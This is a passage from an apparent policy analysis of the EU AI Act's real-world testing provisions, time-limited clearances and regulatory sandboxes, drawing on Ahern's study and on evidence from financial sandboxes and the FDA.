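The AI Act also lets providers test Annex III systems in real use before the conformity assessment, under an approved plan and normally with participants' consent. A trial can last six months and can be extended once for another six. That may be long enough to show that hiring software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but it is too short to show how well the people it favoured do their jobs two years later. Trials can also easily miss rare harms. If 3,000 people use a system without injury, the provider can be 95% confident only that it injures fewer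 than about one in 1,000 users.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming evidence. Under such a rule, the Swedish screening software could have entered routine use after the interim analysis and lost its clearance if the final results had been bad or never arrived. The proposal resembles the two-stage policy of Guerreiro and colleagues. It works only if the regulator is willing to remove a product that hospitals have come to rely on.

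EU lawmakers have high hopes for regulatory sandboxes, the AI Act's scheme for supervised testing. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that they will attract many firms. Taking part is voluntary, the authority can't relax the rules, and a firm that completes the programme still gets no presumption that its system complies. Firms may also worry about revealing confidential information. A firm that follows the harmonised standards does get that presumption, so once the standards exist it may see little reason to join a sandbox.

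Results from finance, where sandboxes began about a decade ago, are modest. Ahern cites studies in which investment in financial technology rose after countries introduced sandboxes, though this could be partly because their governments were already friendly to the industry. Policymakers report mixed effects on competition, and there is little research on whether sandboxes work. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time and directly help only the firms that get in.

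A sandbox can still shorten delays if they arise mainly because nobody knows what evidence to provide, as Stern found they did for new types of device in America. But an authority that gives the answers privately to a few firms will achieve much less than the FDA did by publishing guidance, unless it also publishes what it has learned.
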